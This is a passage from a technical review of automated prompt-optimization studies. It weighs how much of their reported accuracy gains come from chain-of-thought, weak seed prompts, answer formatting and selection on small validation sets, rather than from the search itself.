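| Object counting (210) | 71.0 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| StrategyQA (100) | 65.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| LogiQA 2.0 (160) | 59.0 | 59.7 | 61.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Date understanding (329) | 76.1 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

On GSM8K, RIOT scored 21.0 points higher than the zero-shot prompt. The few-shot prompt had already added 13.2 of those points, and RIOT added the other 7.8. On StrategyQA, RIOT's gain over the zero-shot prompt was 8.8 points, of which the few-shot prompt had added 5.8 and RIOT 3.0. Someone who would otherwise have put a few solved questions in the prompt gains only the points RIOT added. On object counting, the choice of baseline hardly matters, because the examples added almost nothing.

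These gains don't include the benefit of chain-of-thought over direct answering, because the seed prompt already included an instruction to reason. The GSM8K gain would probably have been larger than 21.0 against a direct-answer baseline, but the study didn't include one.

The few-shot chain-of-thought baseline may be weaker than its name suggests, because its GSM8K examples show each question followed only by its answer. Examples with full reasoning might have scored higher and reduced the 7.8-point gain. It is a little odd that examples without reasoning raised accuracy by 13.2 points, but they may have helped with the format. The seed prompt specified "Answer: $VALUE", which a model could take as a request for a dollar sign, while the examples showed a plain number. One of the rival searches ended with a prompt that forbids additional symbols around the number. If format was the problem,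 part of the 21.0-point gain also came from fixing it.

On GSM8K, the paper's method scored 2.2 points higher than the best baseline, DSPy's search, which scored 79.0%. The paper's introduction reports a lead of 4.6 points over the leading baseline, but that is the lead over APE, which scored 76.6%.

The GSM8K gains are also uncertain. Zhou, Shi and colleagues report a spread of ±1.2 for RIOT, measured by answering the same 100 questions five times with the same prompt. This doesn't include variation from the choice of questions or from the search itself. A 7.8-point gain is about eight questions. If the two prompts were tested on separate sets of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the gain would be about ±11.6 points, though using the same questions for both narrows it. The search is also sensitive to the model it uses to compare sentences. When the researchers replaced that model with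 an older one, GSM8K accuracy was 60.2%, the same as with the seed prompt.

The same search improved accuracy far less with a better model. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 93.4% on GSM8K with the zero-shot seed prompt and 95.0% after a RIOT search, a gain of 1.6 points.

### Baselines in recent papers

Singh, Yadav and Blanco made chain-of-thought their main baseline. Their method, ETGPO, sorts a model's wrong answers into types of error and appends advice about the ten most common. Its seed is "Please think step by step and then solve the task." In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026), they explain that the rival searches also start by improving a chain-of-thought prompt. The seed stays at the top of the final prompt, so the gain measures what the added advice is worth. Average accuracy on six benchmarks, in per cent, was:

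| Prompt | GPT-4.1 mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| MIPROv2 | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| GEPA | 67.7 | 75.9 |
| ETGPO | 69.1 | 77.5 |

GEPA's gain with GPT-4.1 mini is 1.6 points here and 12.2 in its own paper. Different benchmarks and seeds explain some of this gap, but both studies tested the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The chain-of-thought baseline scored 49.3% in Agrawal and colleagues' study and 47.1% in Singh and colleagues' study, while GEPA's prompt scored 59.3% and 49.1%. The baseline scores are too close to explain the difference in gains on this test. One search may have found a better prompt. Singh and colleagues' scores are also more precise, because they had the model attempt each problem 64 times, compared with five for Agrawal and colleagues.

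At the other extreme, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, started from questions that leave out information the model needs. Their method, AGOPS, searches for guidelines that tell people what to put in a prompt. A language model plays the person. It receives the incomplete question, the guidelines and the reference answer, and writes a fuller prompt for a second model to answer. These are the results for two of the four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini answering:

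| Prompt | GSM8K, details missing | Medical questions, details missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original incomplete question | 1.1% | 87.7% |
| After MIPROv2 | 4.2% | 86.4% |
| After GEPA | 1.2% | 87.9% |
| Simulated writer, no guidelines | 8.9% | 74.9% |
| Simulated writer, AGOPS guidelines | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| Complete question | 96.4% | 98.6% |

Richter and colleagues report gains of 15.5 to 81.7 points over a simulated writer without guidelines. On the medical questions, that writer's prompts scored 12.8 points lower than the original question, so the reported gain of 15.5 is a gain of 2.7 over what the user first typed. On GSM8K the gain is very large over either baseline, but it comes from added information rather than better wording. The simulated writer could see the answer, while MIPROv2 and GEPA could only rephrase a general instruction, which cannot recover a missing number. The researchers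 rejected prompts that copied too much of the answer, but they acknowledge that their measure of copying misses paraphrases. They did not test the guidelines with real users.

Some papers use no fixed baseline. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines the gain of each edit as the new prompt's accuracy minus the previous prompt's. If accuracy goes from 60% to 66%, then to 64%, then to 70%, the edits gain 6, −2 and 6 points, which sum to the 10-point gain over the first prompt. This is useful for studying which edits help, but a single edit's gain doesn't show how accurate the first prompt was. On the paper's mathematics tasks, prompts already averaged 97%, so later edits could add at most about 3 points.

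### Why researchers start from a weak prompt

A weak seed makes the gain over the seed look large, but there are good reasons to use one. *ESPO* (2026) starts from a minimal prompt to test whether a search can recover from a bad start. It also needs a shared starting point because some competing methods, including MIPROv2, can only rewrite or extend an existing instruction. *SEPO* (2026) uses the same generic three-line prompt for every benchmark to keep the researchers' own knowledge of a task out of the result. Since that prompt already includes "Reason step by step", gains over it leave out most of the ordinary chain-of-thought gain. Many users also write short, incomplete prompts, so a weak seed can be a realistic starting point.

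Starting the search from a poor prompt can also lower the final accuracy. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that their searches could not infer all the rules of a complex task without a hand-written seed prompt that stated them. A company that already has a careful prompt would normally start from it, and might end with a better prompt but a smaller gain than if it had started from a poor one.

The seed matters less when comparing two search methods, provided both start from the same one. *ESPO* repeated all its searches from a stronger seed that covered the task, the output format and one or two known pitfalls, much as a competent practitioner's first draft would. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering, ESPO's average lead over GEPA on seven benchmarks was 3.76 points from the weak seed and 4.79 from the strong one. These leads don't measure ESPO's gain over either seed.

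## How much of the gain remains over a stronger prompt, on new questions?

A prompt found by search is usually only slightly more accurate than a prompt that already gets the model to reason. In most of the direct comparisons below, it scored less than four points higher, and in some it scored lower. The gain on the validation questions used in the search can be several times larger, because part of the winning prompt's score is luck.

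### Manual prompts in 2023

In *Revisiting Automated Prompting*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) noticed that researchers had compared automated prompting methods with training the model further, but not with prompts a person could write in a few minutes. They tested two automated methods, AutoPrompt and DART, on RoBERTa-large, a 354-million-parameter model that fills in blanks in text. A manual prompt for film reviews put "It was ___." after the review and counted "good" as positive and "bad" as negative. AutoPrompt searched for ten extra tokens to insert and for the words that should stand for each label. DART turned the manual prompt into adjustable numbers and trained them.

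The experiment covered six classification tasks with 8, 16, 100 or 1,000 training examples per class, making 24 set-ups. The manual prompt ranked first in 13 and second in 8. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the manual prompt scored 74.1% with 16 examples per class, against 59.5% for DART and 53.4% for AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt seems to have had too little data to find sensible labels. With eight film reviews per class, it selected "impunity" as the label for negative and "ASHINGTON" for positive.

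The manual prompts also had a small advantage. Zhou and colleagues chose each one from four to six candidates by its score with 16 examples per class, then used that same score in the comparison. Without the six set-ups that had 16 examples per class, the manual prompt still came first in 9 of 18. Every method also trained the model itself on the examples, which today's prompt searches don't do, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. But their advice to include a manual prompt as a baseline still holds.

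### How much arrives with chain-of-thought alone

The clearest recent evidence comes from a Stanford study of November 2025. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, worked with HELM, a collection of benchmarks whose public leaderboard usually gives every model the same fixed prompt. They ran six models on seven benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four sets of medical questions. Each model answered under five prompts:

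- HELM's own instruction, which does not ask for reasoning;
- the same instruction in the template of DSPy, the toolkit that includes MIPROv2;
- the DSPy version with a request for step-by-step reasoning;
- a prompt from BFRS, a random search over sets of up to three worked examples;
- a prompt from MIPROv2.

Both searches started from HELM's instruction and also asked for reasoning. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven benchmarks:

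| Model | HELM's prompt | DSPy template | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
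| Average | 60.5 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 66.2 |

The two searches together average 66.3%, 5.8 points above HELM's prompt. The template added 0.9 points, the request for reasoning 4.8, and the search 0.1.

The study's main result, an average improvement of 6%, is based on choosing the prompt that scored highest for each model on the test questions, a choice nobody could make in advance. For o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the six, that prompt did not ask for reasoning.

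Prompt search did not make up for leaving out reasoning. On MedCalc-Bench, where the model computes a medical value from a patient's notes, Aali and colleagues compared three prompts without reasoning (HELM's prompt and two found by search) with three that included it. GPT-4o averaged 19.9% without reasoning and 26.8% with it, and Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without it and 21.7% with it.

Search raised some scores and lowered others, which the averages don't show. On MMLU-Pro, BFRS took GPT-4o from 67.6% with chain-of-thought to 71.1%, while MIPROv2 took Llama 3.3 from 68.5% down to 56.5%. Both searches had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for that benchmark. GEPA improved on HELM's MMLU-Pro prompt for most models, as the researchers reported, but it scored lower than plain chain-of-thought on four of the six and averaged 69.6% against 72.3%. Search did best on IFEval, a test of whether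 a reply obeys explicit instructions, where Qwen3 4B rose from 65.4% to 75.3% with chain-of-thought and reached 78.4% with GEPA and 78.8% with MIPROv2.

The study ran each search only once. It also kept replies under 200 tokens, which may have reduced the benefit of reasoning under every prompt that asked for it. Its significance tests compare each method with HELM's prompt, not the searches with chain-of-thought. HELM's prompt did not force models to answer without reasoning, and every model scored above 80% on GSM8K with it. This suggests that they often worked the problems out anyway, so the 4.8 points probably understate what written reasoning is worth. Still, the searches did not, on average, add to the gain from reasoning, although their prompts were much longer. The chain-of-thought prompt added 164 tokens to each question, while BFRS added 1,741 and MIPROv2 added 1,816.

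### A search that kept the answer format

If most of the gain comes from reasoning, a search that cannot add reasoning should gain very little. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, comes close to testing this, although that was not its purpose. It compared four techniques on GPT-4o mini: a short instruction, the instruction with a fixed set of worked examples, the instruction with the five most similar examples for each question, and an automated search. Each technique had 100, 200 or 300 examples to draw on, and the search used half of them for training and half for validation. These are the average accuracies over six datasets, in per cent:

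| Technique | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only (no examples) | 74.50 | 74.50 | 74.50 |
| Fixed worked examples | 76.92 | 77.83 | 76.92 |
| Five most similar examples | 75.75 | 77.25 | 78.33 |
| Searched instruction | 74.08 | 74.25 | 74.00 |

The searched instructions scored slightly lower on average than the instruction the search started from. Across the 18 combinations of six datasets and three sizes, they scored higher in 6, lower in 11 and the same in 1.

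The set-up probably explains much of this. The original instructions demanded a bare answer, such as "True" or "False", and the model that wrote the revisions was told to keep the output format. A rewrite could therefore clarify the task but could hardly ask for written steps. On the elementary mathematics questions, where steps should help most, the original instruction scored 54.5% and the searched versions scored between 51.5% and 56.0%. The study had no chain-of-thought condition, so it did not measure how much written steps would have improved accuracy there. It also allowed only three rounds of revision.

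None of its differences is statistically reliable. On each dataset with a single best configuration, the researchers compared it with the runner-up on the same 200 test questions. None of the eight comparisons was significant, even before correction for multiple comparisons, and every corrected p-value was 1.000. These tests cover only the top two configurations, so they don't show whether a searched instruction beat its starting point. With 200 questions, a single score near 75% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is more than any technique gained on average. The results are consistent with a search that has no effect, or with one that raises or lowers accuracy by a point or two.

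### GEPA against a hand-written prompt

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, gave a hand-written prompt its own condition. They used two reasoning models that they could run on a laptop, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Since both models reason unasked, even the shortest prompt already had most of the benefit of chain-of-thought. Each model answered the same 500 questions from HotpotQA and 250 from MATH-500 under four conditions:

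- a one-line instruction, which for mathematics said to solve the problem and put the final answer in a box;
- the prompt that GEPA reached from that line;
- the one-line instruction plus a page of advice from SkillOpt, a search in which a second model proposes small edits and the program keeps an edit only if the score on a selection set rises;
- a hand-written prompt of a few sentences, which for mathematics asked for concise step-by-step reasoning and an answer in its simplest form.

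Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the revisions in both searches. The MATH-500 columns show accuracy in per cent, and the HotpotQA columns show F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

| Condition | MATH-500, DeepSeek | MATH-500, Qwen | HotpotQA, DeepSeek | HotpotQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 85.2 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| GEPA | 90.8 | 90.4 | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| SkillOpt | 85.6 | 86.4 | 75.3 | 78.9 |
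| Hand-written | 87.2 | 86.8 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

On MATH-500, GEPA gained 5.6 points over the one-line prompt with DeepSeek and 7.6 with Qwen. It gained 3.6 points over the hand-written prompt with each model. The hand-written prompt, a few simple sentences, accounted for about a third of GEPA's gain over the one-line prompt with DeepSeek and about half with Qwen. SkillOpt scored below the hand-written prompt with both models.

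GEPA's lead of 3.6 points over the hand-written prompt is nine problems out of 250. GEPA's prompt and the one-line prompt had different outcomes on 22 problems with DeepSeek and 25 with Qwen. If GEPA's prompt and the hand-written one differed about as often, the 95% interval on each lead would be roughly ± 3.8 points, so either lead alone could be zero. Both models show the same lead, which is some evidence that it is real. An earlier run of the Qwen experiment gave GEPA a lead of 2.0 points, though between 24 and 40 calls in each condition of that run failed and scored zero.

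On HotpotQA, no other prompt beat the one-line prompt. With Qwen, GEPA returned that prompt unchanged, and all 500 replies were identical. With DeepSeek, GEPA's new prompt scored 0.6 points lower, which is within chance. The hand-written prompt scored 2.1 points lower with DeepSeek and 2.4 lower with Qwen, both more than chance would explain. It told the models to use only the given paragraphs, combine facts from several of them and reply with the exact short answer, which they seem to have done well enough without being told.

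SkillOpt did worst on HotpotQA, apparently because of how the benchmark scores long answers. With DeepSeek, its one accepted edit told the model to include qualifiers, as in "8,211 at the 2010 census". If the reference answer is just "8,211", the longer reply contains the right word and three others (the scoring ignores "the"). Its precision is 1/4 and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4

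So a correct answer loses more than half its credit. GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek contained a similar rule and did much less damage, so the rule may not explain the whole loss.

### What the gain on mathematics consisted of

Giummarra and colleagues read every MATH-500 problem on which DeepSeek's result changed between the one-line prompt and GEPA's. Eighteen answers went from wrong to right and four went the other way, a net gain of 14 problems or 5.6 points. In 12 of the 18, the reply to the one-line prompt had reached the 4,096-token limit without giving an answer. In the other 6, the model had reached the right value but in a form that the scoring program rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case where GEPA's prompt corrected a mathematical mistake.

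The prompt's wording is consistent with this. Its instructions are to output only the boxed answer, to keep exact values such as 12π, and to write the letter of a multiple-choice answer in the form the reference answers use. These are legitimate ways to score higher, but a higher token limit might have recovered some of the 12 missing answers without a change of prompt.

The gain with Qwen may be different. GEPA's prompt corrected 22 answers and made 3 correct answers wrong. One call timed out under each prompt, so failed calls do not explain the difference. Of the net gain of 19 correct answers, 15 came from the 52 intermediate algebra problems, where accuracy rose from 63.5% to 92.3%. The study has no matching audit of Qwen's answers, so the share of the gain that came from format or unfinished replies is unknown. Qwen replied faster with the new prompt, in 99 seconds on average instead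 of 143, but used 63% more tokens in total because the long prompt was sent with every problem.

### Large gains over weak starting points

Other studies report very large gains on HotpotQA, where Giummarra and colleagues found none. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and a third search, TextGrad, on this benchmark, and exact matches with the reference answer rose by 21 to 34 points. The prompts these searches found got the model to reason before giving its answer in the required format. Under the study's limit of 200 tokens, 13.9% to 47.0% of replies ended before any answer appeared, and exact match rose further when the researchers raised the limit to 1,024.

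Reasoning may not be the whole explanation, since Ariel and colleagues found that it changed HotpotQA accuracy by only about a point. Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if it has one extra word, so a prompt that specifies answer length can raise the score a lot. The one-line prompt of Giummarra and colleagues already asked for only the short answer, and their models already reasoned, so GEPA could add little through either reasoning or answer length.

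*ESPO* shows how large a gain can become when the seed is deliberately bad. Its seed for classifying tweets tells the model to lean towards "negative". Averaged over seven benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 31.1% with the seeds and 70.9% with GEPA's prompts, a gain of almost 40 points. With Qwen3 32B, the GSM8K seed scored 15.0%, GEPA 35.4% and ESPO 91.4%. The paper attributes the seed's low score to a mismatch in output format. Qwen2.5 7B, an older and much smaller model, scored 88.6% in Pushkin and colleagues' experiment when given only the problem. Most of ESPO's 76-point gain therefore came from undoing the seed's harm to accuracy.

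### Why the best of several prompts looks better than it is

Even a fair baseline does not help if the gain is measured on the same questions used to choose the prompt. If a search writes nine revisions that are all exactly as good as the seed prompt, each will still score a little above or below the seed on the validation questions by luck. The search keeps the highest-scoring one, so it will nearly always report a gain.

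The size of this false gain depends on three things. For each validation question, subtract the seed's score from the revision's score, and let *s* be the standard deviation of those differences. The average difference over *n* questions then has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. The best of *k* such averages lies above zero by about

(*s* / √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*)

GEPA's HotpotQA search with DeepSeek scored *k* = 9 prompts on *n* = 100 questions, and *s* was 0.181. So:

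1. the standard error is 0.181 / 10 = 0.0181, or 1.81 points;
2. √(2 ln 9) = √4.39 = 2.10;
3. the expected false gain is 1.81 × 2.10 = 3.8 points.

GEPA gained 1.3 points on the validation questions, less than one would expect from picking the best of nine prompts that were no better than the seed. On the test set, its prompt scored 0.8 points below the seed.

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the false gain. Going from 9 candidates to 81 raises it by a factor of only 1.4. Revisions that change few answers have a small *s*, which leaves less random variation for the search to select. When every answer is either right or wrong, *s* is roughly the square root of the share of questions on which the two prompts differ, so prompts that differ on 6% of questions have an *s* of about 0.24.

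The formula is approximate and overstates the effect when *k* is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that for four candidates √(2 ln *k*) gives 1.67, while the correct multiplier is 1.03. For nine candidates the correct multiplier is about 1.49, which lowers the 3.8 points to 2.7. Revisions of one prompt also tend to share mistakes, so nine of them have the effect of fewer than nine independent tries.

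Giummarra and colleagues checked the formula with a simulation. They took the real per-question differences, shifted them so that the average was zero, flipped their signs at random, kept the best of *k* results, and repeated this 20,000 times. The table shows the four searches with DeepSeek, with all gains in points:

| Search | *n* | *k* | *s* | False gain by formula | False gain in simulation (median) | Actual validation gain | Test gain |
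|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 0.181 | 3.8 | 2.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.323 | 7.9 | 5.9 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 0.240 | 8.3 | 6.2 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 0.231 | 3.4 | 1.9 | +6.0 | +4.4 |

(The GEPA rows use a combined score for accuracy, format and completed calls, which is why the last test gain is 4.4 and not 5.6.)

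Only GEPA's search on MATH-500 gained more than expected from luck, and only its gain remained on the test set. SkillOpt reported the same 6.0-point gain on MATH-500, but from 50 questions and 20 tries, and nearly all of it disappeared on the test set.

Giummarra and colleagues warn that four searches are too few to make the formula a reliable test, and the largest reversal in their study does not fit it well. With Qwen on HotpotQA, SkillOpt's score on the 100 selection questions rose 15.6 points, from 62.0% to 77.6%, but its prompt lost 3.2 points on the test set. Luck in choosing among 20 edits would be unlikely to produce so large a gain. The starting score is oddly low, since the one-line prompt scored 82.2% on the test questions and a random sample of 100 questions would almost never come out 20 points lower. Something else probably depressed that first score, perhaps failed calls or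 the way SkillOpt presents its starting page of advice. If so, a search could show a large gain just by bringing the score back to its normal level.

### Validation gains and real gains

Hu and Tang measured the inflation directly by scoring the prompts from two searches on 600 questions that the searches never used. Qwen3.5-4B answered, with its built-in reasoning off, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the revisions. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting requests from bank customers) and GSM8K. With only 16 validation questions, GEPA's gains over the seed were, in points:

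| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on 600 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two columns differed by at most 3 points. The small validation set distorted GEPA's score but did not clearly harm its prompts. On TREC, after a longer search, the real gains were 18.5, 20.4 and 19.0 points with 16, 64 and 256 validation questions. With few questions to score, GEPA can try more prompts (91 against 9 in that longer search), which may compensate for the noise. The small set did harm MIPROv2's prompts. Their real gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 questions and 11.4 with 256. On Banking77, the prompts chosen with 16 questions were 1.6 points worse than the seed, although their validation scores implied a gain of 5.

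Agrawal and colleagues measured the gains published in the GEPA paper on separate test questions, so this inflation does not affect them. The final score in the search's own log is inflated, however.

*SPLICE* (2026) found the same pattern when it searched for a prompt to grade the sentiment of sentences. The resulting prompt scored 59.9% on the validation questions, against 54.0% for the seed prompt. On the test questions it scored 56.3% and the seed prompt scored 56.2%, so the gain shrank from 5.9 points to 0.1.

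Choosing the best prompt by its test score reintroduces the same bias. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* examined whether 12 prompt searches for detecting toxic comments in several languages had each discarded a better prompt than the one it returned. When the researchers picked the best candidate on the test questions, it appeared to beat the returned prompt by 2.1 points on average. The candidates were practically equivalent when the researchers picked the best one on half of the questions and scored it on the other half.

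Letting the search read the test questions inflates the gain much more. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tried this as a check on 64 legal questions about hearsay. With the test questions kept apart, GPT-5 went from 44 correct answers to 47. When the same questions also served as feedback for the search, GPT-5 reached 61.

### Searches that start from a good prompt

Comparing against a stronger prompt and testing on new questions can each remove much of a reported gain, and a few experiments do both. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from the best prompt it had already found. With 16 validation questions, the reported further gain was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the gain on new questions was 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. With 256 validation questions, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the gains on new questions were 0.8 and 1.9.

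They saw something similar in a simpler loop, in which Qwen3.5-4B rewrote its own instruction and kept any version that scored better. From a one-sentence seed, the first round of rewriting produced about 90% or more of the final gain, and only 7% of later rewrites on TREC and 20% on Banking77 improved on the version they replaced. When the loop restarted from a competent instruction with 16 questions, its reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on new questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 questions, accuracy on new questions rose by 4.3 and 1.8 points, so a search able to measure small improvements could still find some.

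In a pilot on HotpotQA, Giummarra and colleagues started GEPA and SkillOpt from a hand-tuned seed prompt. GEPA ran for ten hours, tried ten candidates and returned the seed. SkillOpt ran for eleven hours and rejected all 20 proposed edits. The team took this as a sign that there was little left to improve, so they used one-line seeds in the main experiment to leave the searches more room. But the searches may have missed a better prompt. In the main experiment, a single line beat the hand-written prompt by more than two points, so it would probably have beaten the hand-tuned seed too if that seed resembled the hand-written prompt. GEPA and SkillOpt tend to add advice and seldom cut a prompt down to one sentence.

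The best evidence that prompt search can produce lasting gains comes from a harder task than answering benchmark questions. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to optimize the two prompts of a system in which GPT-5.4 searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The score runs from 0 to 1, with no credit for a wrong answer and partial credit for how well the citations support the claims. GEPA had 24 training and 24 validation tasks, and the test set had 500 tasks on topics that appeared in neither.

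In one search, the score rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks, from 0.672 to 0.874, and by 0.079 on the test tasks, from 0.702 to 0.781. Two more searches gained 0.290 and 0.147 on the validation tasks, and 0.130 and 0.112 respectively on the test tasks. The real gain, measured on the test tasks, was under half the reported validation gain in two of the three searches, but clearly above zero in all three.

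Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions and answers, copied in by the model that wrote the revisions. This list is unlikely to explain the inflated validation score, because the validation tasks had different topics. The list did not help even on the 24 training questions it came from, where the gain was 0.090. The researchers attribute the inflated score to the small validation set and noisy scoring.

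They then deleted the list and kept only the general rules, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation, and checking that the cited page supports the claim. On 100 test tasks, the full prompt gained 0.083 over the seed, and the rules alone gained 0.047, about 57% as much. With so few tasks, neither the gain from the rules nor the remaining 0.036 can be distinguished from zero.

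Lumer and colleagues conclude that a practitioner who wrote down these rules would get most of the improvement without a search. This probably overestimates what a practitioner would achieve, because the rules came from GEPA's prompt. The experiment shows that a person could copy the rules, but it doesn't test whether they would have thought of them beforehand. A prompt written by someone who had never seen GEPA's output would have been a fairer comparison, but the study did not include one.

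## When is searching for a prompt worth it?

Searching for a prompt is worth it if a model fails for a reason that a different prompt could fix, such as an unusual output format, and if there are enough questions to tell a better prompt from a lucky one. It adds little if the model already reasons well without being asked to, or if it lacks the knowledge the task needs. When a search helps, a very simple one often works about as well as an elaborate one.

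### Drafting prompts and keeping the best

Every search described so far drafts prompts and keeps the ones that score well. GEPA also studies the model's failures, and MIPROv2 uses a statistical model to decide what to try next. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, measured what drafting and selecting achieve without these additions. The control has four steps:

1. Pick a few training examples at random.
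2. Show them to a language model and have it draft a prompt.
3. Score the prompt on a fixed set of 15 to 50 validation questions.
4. Keep the prompt if it beats the best one so far, and start again.

The model that writes the prompts is never shown which questions earlier prompts got wrong. This method is nearly the same as APE, from 2022, and Chen uses it as a baseline for newer methods.

The first comparison was with StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the prompt-writing model. The control left that model untrained. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 2024 answered the questions. Accuracy in per cent:

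| Task | Reinforcement learning | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, GLUE and SuperGLUE | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| Classification, BIG-Bench tasks | 57.6 | 57.2 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 54.1 |
| Open-ended BIG-Bench tasks | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| 24 small language tasks | 48.7 | 44.3 |

The differences in the two classification results could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning did better on the other three rows, but on the small language tasks the control reached 48.6% when it ran for 100 passes through the data instead of 30. Chen did not extend the reinforcement learning runs, which might also have improved. The control cost about a third as much per run, mainly because it fits on a cheaper processor.

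The second comparison used the six benchmarks from the GEPA paper. Besides HotpotQA and AIME 2025, they include LiveBench-Math, IFBench (following exact instructions), PUPA (hiding private details from an outside model) and HoVer (checking claims against several articles). A "run" in this table is one question answered or one prompt drafted. The accuracies, in per cent, are for GPT-4.1 mini:

| Benchmark | Unoptimised | GEPA | Control | GEPA's runs | Control's runs |
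|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The control matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer runs and at 32% lower cost. GEPA still scored higher on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math. With Qwen3 8B, it also scored higher on AIME (59.3% to 55.3%), though the averages were again close (62.5% and 62.1%).

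### How much weight the tie can bear

The exact tie is partly a result of the budgets Chen chose. The control's first HoVer search used 620 runs and reached 45.7%, so Chen extended it to about GEPA's budget and reported the longer search. A longer HotpotQA search also did better (63.7%), but the table uses the short one. The control would average 59.6% with the short search on both benchmarks and 61.9% with the long search on both, which would take 2,611 runs. The control is within about 1.5 points of GEPA either way, but which method is ahead depends on the budget.

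Each score also comes from a single search. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, tested prompts for the same six benchmarks five times each and warn that single runs on small benchmarks can mislead. On AIME, a GEPA prompt averaged 44.7%, with a 95% interval from 40.7% to 50.7%. Chen's unoptimised AIME score of 40.0% is also 7 to 9 points below the scores that Agrawal and colleagues and Singh and colleagues measured for the same model, so the 8-point gain on AIME may be mostly noise.

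Dumitrescu and colleagues also got good results from a simple method, in which one AI agent reads the failures and revises a single prompt. It matched or beat GEPA on most of the six benchmarks with between a seventh and half of the evaluation runs. When GPT-5 wrote the prompts, removing the agent's tools for inspecting failures made little difference on public benchmarks but much worse results on specialised company tasks. They suggest that GPT-5 already knew the public benchmarks from training. If so, Chen's control may look better on these benchmarks than it would on an unfamiliar task, where failures give a search more useful information.

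### Three kinds of headroom

*Headroom* is the accuracy a model could still gain on a task through a change of prompt alone. A low score does not guarantee any. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, sort the reasons for a low score into three kinds. They call all three headroom, although they argue that a prompt can fix only the last:

- **Knowledge.** The model does not know what the question requires.
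- **Output length.** The reply hits a length limit before the answer appears.
- **Format.** The model can solve the task but presents the answer in the wrong form, or misreads the instructions.

To test knowledge, Yang and Li used very hard expert questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Six prompting methods each got 2 or 3 of 30 test questions right. GEPA added correct rules to its prompt, such as conventions for writing molecules as text, but they did not help on new questions. Prompting also made little difference on 190 questions from GPQA Diamond, where five prompts scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA accepted none of its revisions in 28 rounds. Calderon and colleagues found that asking for reasoning can help a model recall stored facts, but the models in these tests were already reasoning.

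For output length, they capped replies at 150 tokens. The score fell to 15 out of 100, and none of the six approaches raised it. Under a less extreme limit, a prompt can help the model finish some answers that would otherwise be cut off, as GEPA's prompt did in Giummarra and colleagues' MATH-500 experiment. Raising the limit is usually simpler, though.

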